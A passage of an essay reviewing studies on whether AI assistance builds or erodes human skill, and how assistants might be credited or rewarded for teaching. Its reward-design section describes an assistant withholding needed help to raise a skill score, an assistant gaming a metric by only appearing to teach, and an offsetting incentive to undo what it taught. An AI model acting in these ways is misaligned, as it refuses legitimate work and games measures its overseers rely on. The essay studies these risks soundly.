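This suggests that the tutor should show "compare years" on two regions with no returned goods before using the company's actual data. The supplier's macros are poor teaching examples because they have to handle every exception in the real tables. An analyst who opens one may find the three lines that do the comparison surrounded by twenty about closed shops and changed currencies.

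The teachers in the necklace task already knew which motifs to teach, though. A tutor has to guess which parts of the analyst's work will come up again.

### What call-center workers kept during outages

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers at a software company. A minority got an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats, which they could send, edit or ignore. The rest served as a comparison group. The assistant raised the number of problems these workers resolved per hour by about 15% on average, and by more for new and less skilled workers.

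The system sometimes went down without warning, which let the researchers measure how workers performed without it. Yao notes that workers who had used the assistant still handled chats faster during outages than they had before they got it. The gain was larger for workers who had used the assistant for longer and had followed its suggestions more closely.

Workers could learn from the assistant's suggested replies, even though it gave no lessons and copying its answers would be expected to displace their own effort. A worker reads the whole reply, sends it, and sees within a minute whether it solved the customer's problem. Workers also meet the same few problems many times a week. An analyst who types "compare years" gets none of this, because the steps that produce the table are hidden.

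A reply is also easier to reuse than a procedure. Someone who remembers a good sentence about resetting a password can use it again without knowing why it works. The outages show that workers retained something useful, but not that they could have answered an unfamiliar question better. The outages also interrupted workers' daily use of the assistant only briefly, so they can't show how long the gain would last.

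### Chess concepts from a program

Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach abstractions that came not from a person but from AlphaZero, a program that became far stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself. They searched its internal calculations for patterns that separated positions where it chose one plan from similar positions where it chose another, and treated each pattern as a possible concept.

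They then kept only the concepts that were both teachable and new. A concept was teachable if a weaker version of AlphaZero, after training on examples of it, started to choose the right moves in other positions that used it. It was new if it fitted AlphaZero's own games better than human games.

In the human test, four of the world's best grandmasters first looked for the best move in a set of positions, then studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four scored higher on the final set than on the first, though their gains varied widely.

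The grandmasters attempted every position before they saw AlphaZero's answer. They received no names or explanations for the concepts, so whatever they learned came from comparing its choices with their own. But with four people and no control group, some of the improvement could have come from getting used to this kind of puzzle. The test also came soon after the lesson.

Beginners probably couldn't learn the same way. A grandmaster who sees an odd sacrifice can already explain most of the position and concentrate on the part that doesn't fit, but a beginner wouldn't know which part was odd.

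Weaker players can still learn from chess computers by playing against them. Yao cites a study by Gaessler and Piezunka in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, with most of the gain going to lower-rated players and none to those at world-champion level. The computer serves as the opponent, so players have to find their own moves.

### Three months with a drafting tool

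*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. It tested whether ordinary work with AI builds skill that lawyers keep when they work without it. Patent lawyers draft claims, which define what an invention's owner can stop others from doing, so a careless word can have legal consequences.

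*Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026), a detailed summary in Korean, describes how researchers randomly gave 90 of 133 patent lawyers a writing tool from Google that could rewrite passages, insert text, comment on a draft and look for inconsistencies. The other 43 worked with their usual tools. After about ten days and again after about ninety, everyone drafted part of a patent for an imaginary invention, and only the first group could use AI.

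At the end, everyone also had to correct a faulty draft without AI and write comments on its strengths and weaknesses. A typical fault was the word "essential", which can needlessly narrow a patent. Lawyers from another firm graded all the work without knowing who had used AI.

| Task | Lawyers without the tool | Lawyers with the tool | Advantage of the second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft after about 10 days, with AI | 35 | 70 | 0.34 standard deviations |
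| Draft after about 90 days, with AI | 31 | 67 | 0.38 standard deviations |
| Review after about 90 days, without AI | 29 | 62 | 0.32 standard deviations |

An advantage of 0.34 standard deviations would move a lawyer up about ten places in a ranking of one hundred. Lawyers with less than seven years' experience gained the most in the drafting tasks, but the senior lawyers had the advantage in the review without AI, at 0.45 standard deviations. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* also reports that the junior lawyers showed only the wider spread of scores that Yao describes. The Signal, a newsletter, gives the overall figure for the review without AI.

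Autor and colleagues suggest that people may need a foundation of expertise before they can turn AI assistance into lasting skill. A senior lawyer who reads a suggested claim can ask whether it is too narrow and learn from the answer, while a junior lawyer may only be able to tell that it reads well.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. According to Park, only 24 junior lawyers did the review, and only seven of them had worked without the tool. By a rough calculation, a difference between groups of 7 and 17 people has a margin of error of about 0.9 standard deviations. The juniors could therefore have gained or lost as much as the seniors gained without the experiment detecting it. The wider spread of scores is also hard to interpret with only seven people in the comparison group.

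The seniors' result has another possible explanation. The researchers used AI to generate the faulty draft, and lawyers who had spent three months correcting AI-written text may have become better at finding the mistakes AI makes, a useful skill but a narrower one than legal judgment. Nobody did a review task at the start, so the experiment can't show how much any particular lawyer improved.

Yao found a similar pattern among Codeforces users who reached the finals of one of the two international contests. Among those who started competing after AI coding assistants appeared, a larger shift toward AI-like practice was associated with higher team scores in the finals (p = 0.055). These finalists had qualified without AI, so like the senior lawyers, they already had a solid base of skill. The result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the finalists chose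 for themselves how to practice.

### Better work without better skill

People can perform better after they stop using an assistant simply because it left them something useful. National Law Review's *Does AI Make Lawyers Worse at Thinking?* reports a randomized trial at the University of Minnesota Law School in which students first summarized legal sources and then applied them to a client's problem. Half could use AI for the summary, but nobody could use it for the second task.

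Students who relied on AI wrote much better summaries in less time and then did better on the client's problem too, although the researchers had expected them to do worse once they lost the AI. La Gaceta's *La IA puede acelerar el trabajo jurídico* reports that there were 91 participants and that the researchers found no loss of understanding.

The researchers attribute the later advantage to the better quality of the early work that students were building on. Similarly, an analyst who gets a clean sales table from the supplier in the morning will write better reports in the afternoon, even if the supplier is unavailable by then. The analyst may also have learned something from reading the table, but only a request with entirely new data could show that.

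At the end of the trial, everyone used AI to revise their memo on the client's problem. Weak memos improved, but strong ones often got worse. Building skill may therefore depend on when an assistant leaves a person's work alone, as well as when it offers explanations.

### Finding where practice helps most

Apart from the learning materials, the assistants in these studies were not designed to teach. *Proximal State Nudging*, published in May 2026, presents an assistant designed to teach in tasks such as driving, where a person and a computer share the controls. The idea comes from psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", the range of tasks a learner can do with help but not yet alone.

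The method first estimates where help makes the largest difference. For a situation s, such as entering a particular corner at a particular speed, this is

L(s) = expected reward from s with help − expected reward from s without help

The reward measures how well the drive goes from there. The researchers rescale L to run from 0 to 1 and call it the situation's "learnability". On an easy straight, the learner does equally well with and without help, so L is low.

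The assistant then steers the learner toward situations with high learnability. It considers several short paths from the current position and gives each one a score:

J = w₁ × (average L along the path) + w₂ × R

R is the reward for the path, and the weights w₁ and w₂ set the importance of learning and performance. The assistant takes the first action on the path with the highest score, then repeats the calculation as the situation changes.

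Suppose a driver could take a corner along the usual racing line, with a learnability of 0.2 and a reward of 0.9, or along a wider line, with a learnability of 0.7 and a reward of 0.6. With learnability and reward each weighted at 0.5, as in the experiments, the racing line scores 0.55 and the wide line scores 0.65, so the assistant steers toward the wide line. With weights of 0.2 on learnability and 0.8 on reward, the racing line would score higher, at 0.76 compared with 0.62.

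Finally, the assistant reduces its help in the situations it has steered the learner into. If α is the normal share of control that the assistant takes, its share in situation s is

α(1 − L(s))

With α = 0.8, the assistant takes 60% of the control where L is 0.25 but only 20% where L is 0.75. It withdraws help where help is most useful because learners can't tell whether a good result came from their own steering if the computer was doing most of the steering.

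For the analyst, such an assistant might notice that they write filters as well alone as with help, but make more mistakes with joins when alone. It would suggest a way of building the next report that requires a join, leave most of the join to the analyst, and write the filters itself. The researchers mention programming as a possible extension, with the assistant varying whether it writes a word, a line or a whole function.

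### How well it worked for drivers

The researchers tested the method on 60 people, mostly university students, in a driving simulator. Half drove laps of a race track and half practiced parallel parking. In each task, ten people practiced with the new method, ten practiced alone, and ten practiced with standard shared control, which blends the driver's steering with an expert's in fixed proportions. Everyone drove without help before and after the practice.

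| | Compared with standard shared control | Compared with practicing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Racing: gain in unassisted lap time | About 5 times as large | Smaller |
| Racing: gains in smoothness and similarity to an expert | Larger, but not clearly so | Larger |
| Racing: collisions during practice | Similar | Less than half as many |
| Parking: gain in unassisted parking from a new angle | More than 7 times as large | Larger |
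| Parking: collisions during practice | More | Significantly fewer |

People who practiced parking with the method improved more from both familiar and unfamiliar starting angles, but the differences were weaker from the familiar angle. The advantage at the unfamiliar angle is encouraging, because an abstraction that a person has learned should work in cases they haven't practiced.

The figure of seven is less impressive than it sounds because it is a ratio between two gains. If people with standard shared control improved by half a second, seven times as much would be 3.5 seconds. Standard shared control is also a weak comparison for learning, because the expert had 80% of the control. Practicing alone is a stronger comparison, and it produced the larger improvement in lap time. The researchers suggest that people who practiced alone concentrated on speed and neglected other parts of good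 driving, which is possible, but everyone was told to drive as fast as they could.

The new method's clearest advantage over solo practice was therefore safety. This matters a great deal for driving but less for spreadsheet work, where an analyst can usually try a bad join on a copy of the data without harming anyone.

The experiments also didn't fully test two parts of the method. In the parking task, the researchers gave every path the same reward, so learnability alone decided where the assistant steered. They also estimated learnability in advance from other novice drivers and assumed it would stay fixed during the hour, whereas the full method would follow each learner's progress. The racing group had only two practice laps, and nobody was tested again weeks later.

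L measures how much difference help makes, which isn't quite the same as how much a person can learn. The researchers expect very hard situations to score low because the learner fails even with help. That holds when help is weak, as in their simulated spacecraft landings, where the computer had only 10% of the control. But a strong assistant can succeed in almost any situation. If the analyst needed a statistical model they had never heard of, an AI system could produce it at once and the analyst alone would produce nothing, so L would be close to its maximum. The assistant would then steer the analyst toward the model and withdraw most of its help, even though the analyst was perhaps a year of study away from being able to build it.

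### Letting small mistakes happen

Jonathan Bragg and Emma Brunskill had proposed a simpler method, which *Proximal State Nudging* uses for comparison. Their assistant watches for mistakes by subtracting the value of the learner's action from the value of the best one. An action's value is the total reward the learner can still expect if everything afterward goes as well as possible.

If the difference in value between the learner's action and the best one is below a threshold, the assistant does nothing. Above the threshold, it may replace the learner's action with the best one, and is more likely to do so the larger the difference is. For example, with a threshold of five points, a learner could make a two-point mistake and see what happens, but the assistant would probably prevent a fifty-point mistake.

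This method resembles how a sensible colleague lets an analyst sort a table the wrong way but steps in before the analyst overwrites last year's sales. Unlike Proximal State Nudging, it doesn't direct what the learner works on, so someone who always chooses easy requests will keep practicing what they already know.

It also requires a nearly perfect estimate of the value of every action, and it assumes that learners update their estimates the way a standard learning program does. In the spacecraft simulation, learners who trained with Proximal State Nudging later landed more successfully alone than those who trained with Bragg and Brunskill's method, though both groups performed similarly during training. But these learners were all programs. The researchers didn't compare the methods on people because the expert program that Bragg and Brunskill's method needs was hard to train for the driving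 tasks.

### When a supplied macro becomes the analyst's own

Taken together, the experiments suggest that an analyst can turn a supplied "compare years" into an own abstraction if four conditions hold.

One feature of assistance that builds skill is that the analyst can see the parts and what each one is for. Call-center workers could read every reply, and labels helped students even when the steps were already visible. If a macro has three blocks labeled "make the years comparable", "add up by region" and "divide", the labels help the analyst reason about what to change when the calendar changes.

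The analyst also needs to know enough to judge what they see, as the grandmasters did and the senior lawyers probably did. An analyst who has never joined two tables might need a few simple examples of joins before opening the macro.

People are unlikely to learn a skill only by watching the assistant use it. The assistant could supply "compare years" in full and then leave part of "compare quarters" to the analyst, with less help each time. The mathematics tutor that gave hints and left the solving to the student avoided the loss that ordinary ChatGPT caused. Another easy way to make learners do some of the work is to have them attempt a problem before seeing the answer, as the grandmasters did.

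Finally, the analyst has to use the procedure often enough to remember it. Call-center workers dealt with the same problems every week, but an analyst who compares years only once each January will probably have forgotten how to do the joins by the next January, however good the lesson was.

None of the experiments tested all four conditions together or checked whether people could rebuild a supplied procedure from a blank page several weeks later. The call-center result also shows that people can keep part of a gain when nobody planned for them to learn.

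Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, followed 20 professionals and found that ways of working that preserved people's understanding tended to interfere with finishing the task. Experts more often broke the task into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its work critically. Novices, who had the most to learn, more often delegated and copied, which was least likely to teach them.

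Suppose running the supplied macro takes two minutes. To learn the procedure, the analyst spends half an hour reading the macro, an hour adapting it to quarters and an hour and a half rebuilding it from scratch. These three requests take three hours instead of six minutes. The analyst will still run the macro for ordinary requests, so they save time only when something changes. If they can repair the procedure in 20 minutes but would otherwise lose an hour waiting for the supplier, each change saves 40 minutes, and by the fifth they have recovered the extra time they spent learning.

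With a current AI system, the repair might take two minutes, in which case the lesson may never save as much time as it takes. The lesson would be useful during outages and when the analyst's understanding of the procedure helps them notice an error, such as regional totals that count some shops twice. Catching one such error in a report to the board could matter more than the three hours.

How much a lesson disrupts the work also depends on when it happens. An assistant that weighs performance against learning, as in Proximal State Nudging, could put nearly all the weight on performance when the table is due at four o'clock and shift some to learning on a quiet Friday. The researchers kept their weights fixed, so the experiments don't show whether people would learn as much from lessons that fit around their deadlines.

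## How credit should be assigned

Designers who want an assistant to choose sensibly between supplying and teaching need a way to assign fair credit to both. The worked example can help test such a measure once it includes someone who works without an assistant.

Suppose that person discovers one abstraction every two periods, half as fast as with the tutor. Their power rises from 4 bits in the first period to 6 in the tenth, for a total of about 50.9. The supplier's total is 60 and the tutor's is 59.9.

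### The argument against the supplier

A critic of the supplier could argue as follows:

1. Empowerment means a lasting ability to reach many goals.
2. Without the supplier, the person would have built their own abstractions.
3. The supplied macros stopped this from happening.
4. So the supplier reduced the person's empowerment.

The first premise adds "lasting" to the standard definition. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* gives as a reason that good human collaborators consider how their help will affect the other person over time, and sometimes decline to give it. That is a good reason to care about the future, but a lasting ability can still depend on assistance. A macro saved on the analyst's own computer may outlast the analyst's memory of how to write it. The premise counts against the supplier only if the analyst might lose the macros.

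The second premise is plausible for people who get regular practice. Nearly everyone in the Pattern Builder experiments saved helpers, though they didn't have to. In Wu and colleagues' logic-puzzle experiment, the 75 people who never used the AI went from 2.03 to 3.86 correctly placed objects per minute in a single session. But people can get faster at a puzzle without building an abstraction, and most people in the egg-and-stick experiments never found the rule. If the person in the worked example would have discovered nothing alone, they would have 4 bits of unassisted power with or without the supplier, and the argument would fail.

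The evidence on the third premise is mixed. Fan collects several randomized trials that gave some people access to AI and later tested everyone without it. In trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, people given AI later did about 0.42 standard deviations worse on their own, with the losses mostly among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. Barcaui gave 120 students a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower. In Contractor and Reyes's study of 211 students, by contrast, access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Students who had used the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it.

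"Stopped" therefore seems too strong, although "slowed" is reasonable for people who mostly take finished solutions. If the supplier only halved a person's rate of discovery, that person would have about 5.2 bits of their own power after ten periods, compared with 6.3 for someone who had worked alone.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the critic must also show that the loss is larger than what the macros add. Over ten periods the loss is smaller, and the supplier is about 9.1 bits ahead. The argument is stronger for the periods after the supplier leaves. If it leaves before the eleventh period, the person has 4 bits instead of 6.3. If they then start discovering abstractions at the original rate, the supplier's lead is gone by the fifth period without the supplier.

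The lead of a person supplied with macros eventually disappears even if the supplier stays. With the same four macros, that person remains at 6 bits, while someone working alone passes that level in the eleventh period and has a higher total from the twenty-first. A supplier that kept adding useful macros could keep the person ahead for longer.

### The argument for the supplier

A defender of the supplier could reply with an argument of their own:

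1. A person's power includes the tools they can count on.
2. With the macros, the person can reach more outcomes than without them.
3. The supplier took away nothing the person already had.
4. The person could have learned to build the macros and chose not to.
5. So the supplier increased the person's power, and any skill they now lack is their own choice.

The first premise is reasonable for a file the analyst controls, but weaker for a subscription their employer might cancel.

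The second premise is true for the first eight periods of the example. In the ninth and tenth, someone working alone would also have 6 bits, and after that they would have more. The gain is also much smaller for people who make many mistakes.

The third premise is true in the example, where the person ends with the 4 bits they started with. That rules out deskilling but not harm by the supplier. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) discusses a case in which Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs. If nobody expected a gift, Alice has only failed to benefit Bob. If Alice was obliged to give Bob the clubs, the right comparison is with a world in which he has them, so not giving them counts as harm.

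The fourth premise treats a gradual process as a single decision. An analyst who types "compare years" each morning is choosing to get that day's table, and may never have considered whether to learn joins. People in Huang and Vishnoi's model drift into heavy reliance in much the same way.

The defender might add that if this supplier hadn't provided the macros, another one would have. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe a drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake when rebels were about to kill everyone in it. The refugees would have died either way, but intuitively the drone still harmed them. So a second supplier doesn't excuse the first. The second supplier does matter to a manager predicting how much the analysts will know next year, because blocking only the first may change very little.

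### Three baselines

The critic compares the supplier with a person working alone, while the defender, in the third premise, compares it with the skill the person started with. Beckers and colleagues' definition of harm makes this kind of disagreement explicit. An event harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for them than a default, and people can disagree about the default. In their example, a patient dies because an AI system missed an operable tumor. The family compares this with what a human doctor would probably have found. The hospital replies that the system is more accurate overall, so the fair comparison is with other results of the same policy.

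For the worked example, there are three natural defaults. The last two columns assume that the assistant leaves after the tenth period.

| Baseline | Supplier's credit over ten periods | Tutor's credit over ten periods | Supplier's credit in period 11 | Tutor's credit in period 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's starting skill | +20.0 bits | +19.9 bits | 0 | +3.6 bits |
| No assistant | +9.1 bits | +9.0 bits | −2.3 bits | +1.3 bits |
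| The best available teaching | +0.1 bits | 0 | −3.6 bits | 0 |

The best available teaching here is the tutor itself, so its own credit is zero.

Starting skill is the easiest baseline to measure, but using it gives an assistant credit for things it didn't do. An assistant that sat idle for ten periods would be credited with 10.9 bits, all from the analyst's own discoveries. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a related problem in a simulated program that loses points if it becomes impossible to return to the starting state. In a sushi restaurant with a conveyor belt, the program takes a dish off the belt so that a hungry customer can't eat it. An assistant that lost points for any change in the analyst's skill would similarly have a reason to stop the analyst from learning.

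The no-assistant baseline avoids this because both sides of the comparison include the person's own discoveries. But it can create a different bad incentive, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In their example, a program gets a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks, and a penalty for any difference from what would have happened if it had done nothing. The program rescues the vase, collects the reward, and then puts the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty. *Low impact agency* (2023) notes that a program with this baseline has a reason to undo its earlier actions even if undoing them does harm. A tutor with such a penalty would have a reason to make the analyst forget what it taught. One precaution is to penalize only losses of ability, as one of the measures that Krakovna and colleagues compare does.

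Krakovna and colleagues prevent offsetting by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, instead of doing nothing from the beginning. This works badly for the supplier if the comparison covers only the current period, because it misses the delayed effect of the practice the person loses. The supplier gets credit for 2 bits every period, or 20 in total, because at each step the person would have only 4 bits without it. To include delayed effects, Krakovna and colleagues compare what would happen later if the action were taken with what would happen later if it were not.

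In the worked example, this changes when the supplier earns its credit. Supplying macros for one period gives the person 6 bits immediately, but delays everything they would have learned alone by one period. In the first period, the two effects cancel out, because the person loses the 6 bits they would have had in period ten. The credit is zero in the first two periods and rises to 2 bits in each of the last two, when little time is left to benefit from practice. The total is again 9.1 bits, as with the no-assistant baseline. If the person will keep working for twenty periods, the credit for the first period is −1.4 bits. It can therefore be good to give an analyst a macro in their last month even if it would have been bad to give them the same macro when they started.

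The best-teaching baseline is demanding, since it counts an idle assistant as causing the person a loss of 9 bits over ten periods. The standard also rises whenever somebody invents a better tutor, even if the assistant hasn't changed. This baseline makes sense when someone has taken on a duty to teach. Beckers and colleagues mention a person who promises to water a neighbor's plants and doesn't. A company that sells its assistant to schools as a tutor has made a similar promise, while a company that sells a spreadsheet add-in generally hasn't.

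The no-assistant baseline seems the fairest for most assistants, but it is also the hardest to observe, since nobody can watch the same analyst work both with and without the assistant.

### Two figures instead of one

Measured against the no-assistant baseline, the supplier and the tutor receive almost the same credit over ten periods. Those totals don't reflect how different the two people's positions are once the assistants leave.

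Reporting assisted and unassisted power separately avoids this. The supplier's record would then read "9.1 bits ahead while present, 2.3 bits behind after leaving". *Proximal State Nudging* similarly treats performance with and without assistance as two objectives, and plots every method on both.

When a manager has to choose, the two figures need weights, and a natural weight is the chance that the assistant will be missing when the analyst needs it. In the sixth period, the analyst has 6 bits with the supplier running and 4 without it, while someone who had worked alone would have about 5.2. On average, the analyst with the supplier is better off unless the chance of an outage is above about 42%. That threshold falls to 19% by the eighth period, and by the ninth any chance of an outage is enough to favor working alone. Two managers who agree on every figure could still choose differently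 if they disagree about whether to trust the supplier's contract.

### What rewarding teaching would encourage

If designers want more teaching, they could reward the assistant for it. *Brainrot* (2026) proposes rewarding critical thinking in training, alongside other rewards that promote the user's well-being. In its example, the assistant asks the user relevant questions instead of giving a long answer.

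The simplest reward would be the person's later unassisted skill, but this could encourage the assistant to withhold help. In the worked example, the supplier's best policy under this reward is to do nothing, because that leaves the person with 6.3 bits instead of 4. An assistant that teaches poorly could get more reward by refusing to help. For example, an analyst with a table due at four o'clock would get a hint instead of the table.

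Designers can also give users less credit for relying more on the assistant. In one experiment, *Designing Against Deskilling* gave participants 10 points for a correct answer if they had used no AI or only guided help, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. The scheme sensibly doesn't deduct points for guidance. But suppose a participant has a 20% chance of solving a problem alone, guidance and intermediate results wouldn't help, and the AI's complete answer is always correct. Working alone earns 2 points on average and asking for the answer earns 1, so the scheme rewards working alone even though the participant will probably get the problem wrong. That is fine for a practice problem, but not for work that needs to be correct, such as a report to the board.

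Another risk is that the assistant imposes lessons on people who don't want them. *Course design in the age of AI* (2026) models a teacher designing tasks for a student who could have AI do them. The better the AI, the more the teacher has to distort the course to get the student to work, and the less the student learns. Students gain more if they start with more skill, are more motivated or learn faster. An assistant rewarded for total skill gained would therefore have reason to focus on able and willing people and neglect the beginners who most need a tutor. Measuring the gain in bits of power would partly correct this, because in the worked example a person's first abstraction adds 0.64 bits and their ninth adds 0.23.

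The assistant could also learn to do things that only look like teaching, such as asking questions, because questions are easier to count than learning. Carnegie Mellon University's *Reflection Prompts Can Slow Down Learning, CMU Study Shows* reports that people who spent more time reflecting didn't learn more, and sometimes learned less. Earlier work by two researchers there found that practice with personal feedback was more effective than listening to a lecture. Fan describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues in which 329 students got direct feedback on their work, prompts to reflect, or both. Students who got both were the most likely to revise their work, at 27.5%, compared with 12.1% of those who got only the prompts. Novices often didn't know what to do with a question alone. Rewarding an assistant for asking questions would have favored prompts alone, the least effective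 of the three approaches.

Even a reward based on real test scores is flawed if it measures the difference between a first test and a last one, because the assistant gains as much from a low first score as from a high last one. Someone other than the assistant's developer should choose both tests.

A more modest option is to reward the assistant for leaving some of the work to the person. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) finds that preserving practice during AI-assisted work raises the lowest level to which skill can fall and weakens the cycle in which lower skill leads to more AI use. If people keep practicing enough, the model no longer has separate high-skill and low-skill long-run outcomes. The assistant wouldn't have to teach anything, but its designers would still have to decide which work to leave to the person.

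### Choosing not to learn

An analyst who is about to move into management may have good reason not to learn. If they knowingly accept being 2.3 bits behind later in exchange for being 9.1 bits ahead now, it would be odd to blame the supplier for the later deficit. That deficit is still worth reporting because the employer may want to know who can build reports during an outage.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude takes a similar view of adults who make such choices. It describes paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful, and support for a person's growth as a sign of real care. It makes exceptions for people who say they want to improve and for cases where Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in the person's interest. The second exception leaves a lot to Claude's judgment, particularly with beginners.

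A beginner can't easily judge what they give up by relying on an assistant. A new analyst who has never joined two tables doesn't know that people who have done it many times start to notice when a total looks too high. Asking whether they would endorse their reliance after thinking it over doesn't help much, because they would still lack the relevant knowledge. Asking them again in five years may not settle it either, because they will probably be glad of whichever choice they made, whether they learned joins or used the time to become a manager.

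One reasonable response is to let beginners try working alone before they choose. In the worked example, two periods of unaided work before the supplier arrives lower the ten-period total from 60 bits to 56. In return, the person has discovered one abstraction and has some idea of what discovering more would be like. A company could make this the default for new analysts. That is mildly paternalistic, but the loss is small and anyone could opt out at any time.

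How much protection a beginner needs also depends on whether they can decide to learn later. In the worked example, they can start learning in any period and lose only time by waiting. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* likewise assumes that practice can always restore skill, but acknowledges that relearning may become harder in some fields after long disuse. The case for making practice the default is stronger in those fields.

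### What usage data show

Fan argues that developers can't assign credit from the large amounts of data they already collect on how people use assistants, because of what Fan calls the stock-formation gap. Usage data show people applying their stock of existing skill, but not whether they are forming new skill.

The largest such dataset, the Anthropic Economic Index, draws on more than four million conversations. It records what people were working on and roughly how they worked with the assistant, but not what they could do alone before or after. Fan combined it with data on the education required for 670 American occupations. AI use averaged 12–13% in occupations that need at least a bachelor's degree and less than 1% in those that need little preparation. The data therefore come mostly from skilled work. They don't show whether any particular user is an expert or just starting out, and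 coursework alone accounts for about one conversation in eight.

In the worked example, the supplier's records would show someone running macros successfully in all ten periods. The tutor's records might show someone asking for less and less help, which a developer could easily mistake for dissatisfaction. The person who works alone wouldn't appear in either set of records.

Platforms with built-in tests provide more evidence. Fan describes a study by Rismanchian and colleagues of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve, and their scores rose on unsupervised tests but fell on supervised ones. The Codeforces data, which includes contest ratings, is another partial exception, but general-purpose assistants have no comparable measure.

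### How HumanAgencyBench scores support for learning

Another approach is to examine the assistant's replies. *HumanAgencyBench* has 500 simulated requests for its "Encourage Learning" test, in which a user asks for guidance toward an answer. Each reply starts with 10 points, and another AI model deducts points, down to a minimum of zero.

| Fault in the reply | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Gives the final answer or a complete solution | 7 |
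| Gives a method that requires no thought from the user | 5 |
| Asks no guiding questions | 4 |
| Leaves out necessary background | 4 |
| Doesn't help the user continue learning | 2 |
| Is confusing or at the wrong level | 2 |

In one test, a statistics student asks why a measure of fit keeps falling as they add variables, but doesn't want a direct explanation. Claude 3 Haiku explained it anyway and scored zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested that the student add random variables to a small dataset and watch what happened, and it scored 10.

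The 25 models in the main results, all from 2024 and 2025, averaged 33.5% on this test, and the best scored 62%. The researchers later tried different general instructions on nine models from 2026. Telling a model to support the user's autonomy, rather than to follow requests directly and efficiently, raised its learning score by 10.7 percentage points on average, even though the instruction didn't mention teaching. Part of the score therefore depends on how a company sets up its assistant.

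The test is useful for finding assistants that give away answers when someone has asked them not to. But it covers only a single reply to a simulated user, so nobody learns anything during it. A reply with good questions gets full marks whether or not the questions would help a real student. The researchers warn developers against treating the score as a target.

### Tests without the assistant

Fan proposes measuring what people can do alone by linking their usage records, with their consent, to tests they take without AI. The tests should include a baseline measure of skill, a delayed one, and new problems on the same topic. The analyst, for example, could build one familiar and one unfamiliar report without AI every three months.

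If each test took half a day, testing would take two days a year, or a little under 1% of the analyst's working time. The tests could be shorter, since Fan cites evidence that as few as 14 open-ended questions, scored by AI, can be reliable enough. Some of the time would also serve as practice, because the analyst would be doing the work alone.

The harm to privacy could be larger. A manager who saw the results might use them to decide whom to promote or dismiss, and analysts would then have a reason to hide their use of AI. Fan recommends that researchers control the data, that people be able to opt out without penalty, and that nobody use the results for important decisions about individuals. These rules would protect analysts but stop the manager from finding out which of them could cope with an outage. A company that needs to know how well it would cope could test whole teams instead.

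Regular tests would reveal deskilling but not skill non-formation. The person in the worked example would score 4 bits on every test with the supplier, and the scores wouldn't show that they could have reached 6.3. Detecting non-formation requires a comparison group, and a large one if the effects are small. A simple comparison needs about 100 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, and about 1,600 per group for 0.1.

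Several AI companies already offer learning modes that give hints instead of answers, and these modes would be good candidates for such a trial. As of mid-2026, Fan had found no public evaluation of whether people learn more with any of them.

A large retail chain could run a version of this trial by giving the supplier to a random half of its new analysts six months before the others, then testing everyone on a report none of them had built before. The analysts would get less done while they waited, and the company would have to decide whether knowing the supplier's effect was worth that delay.
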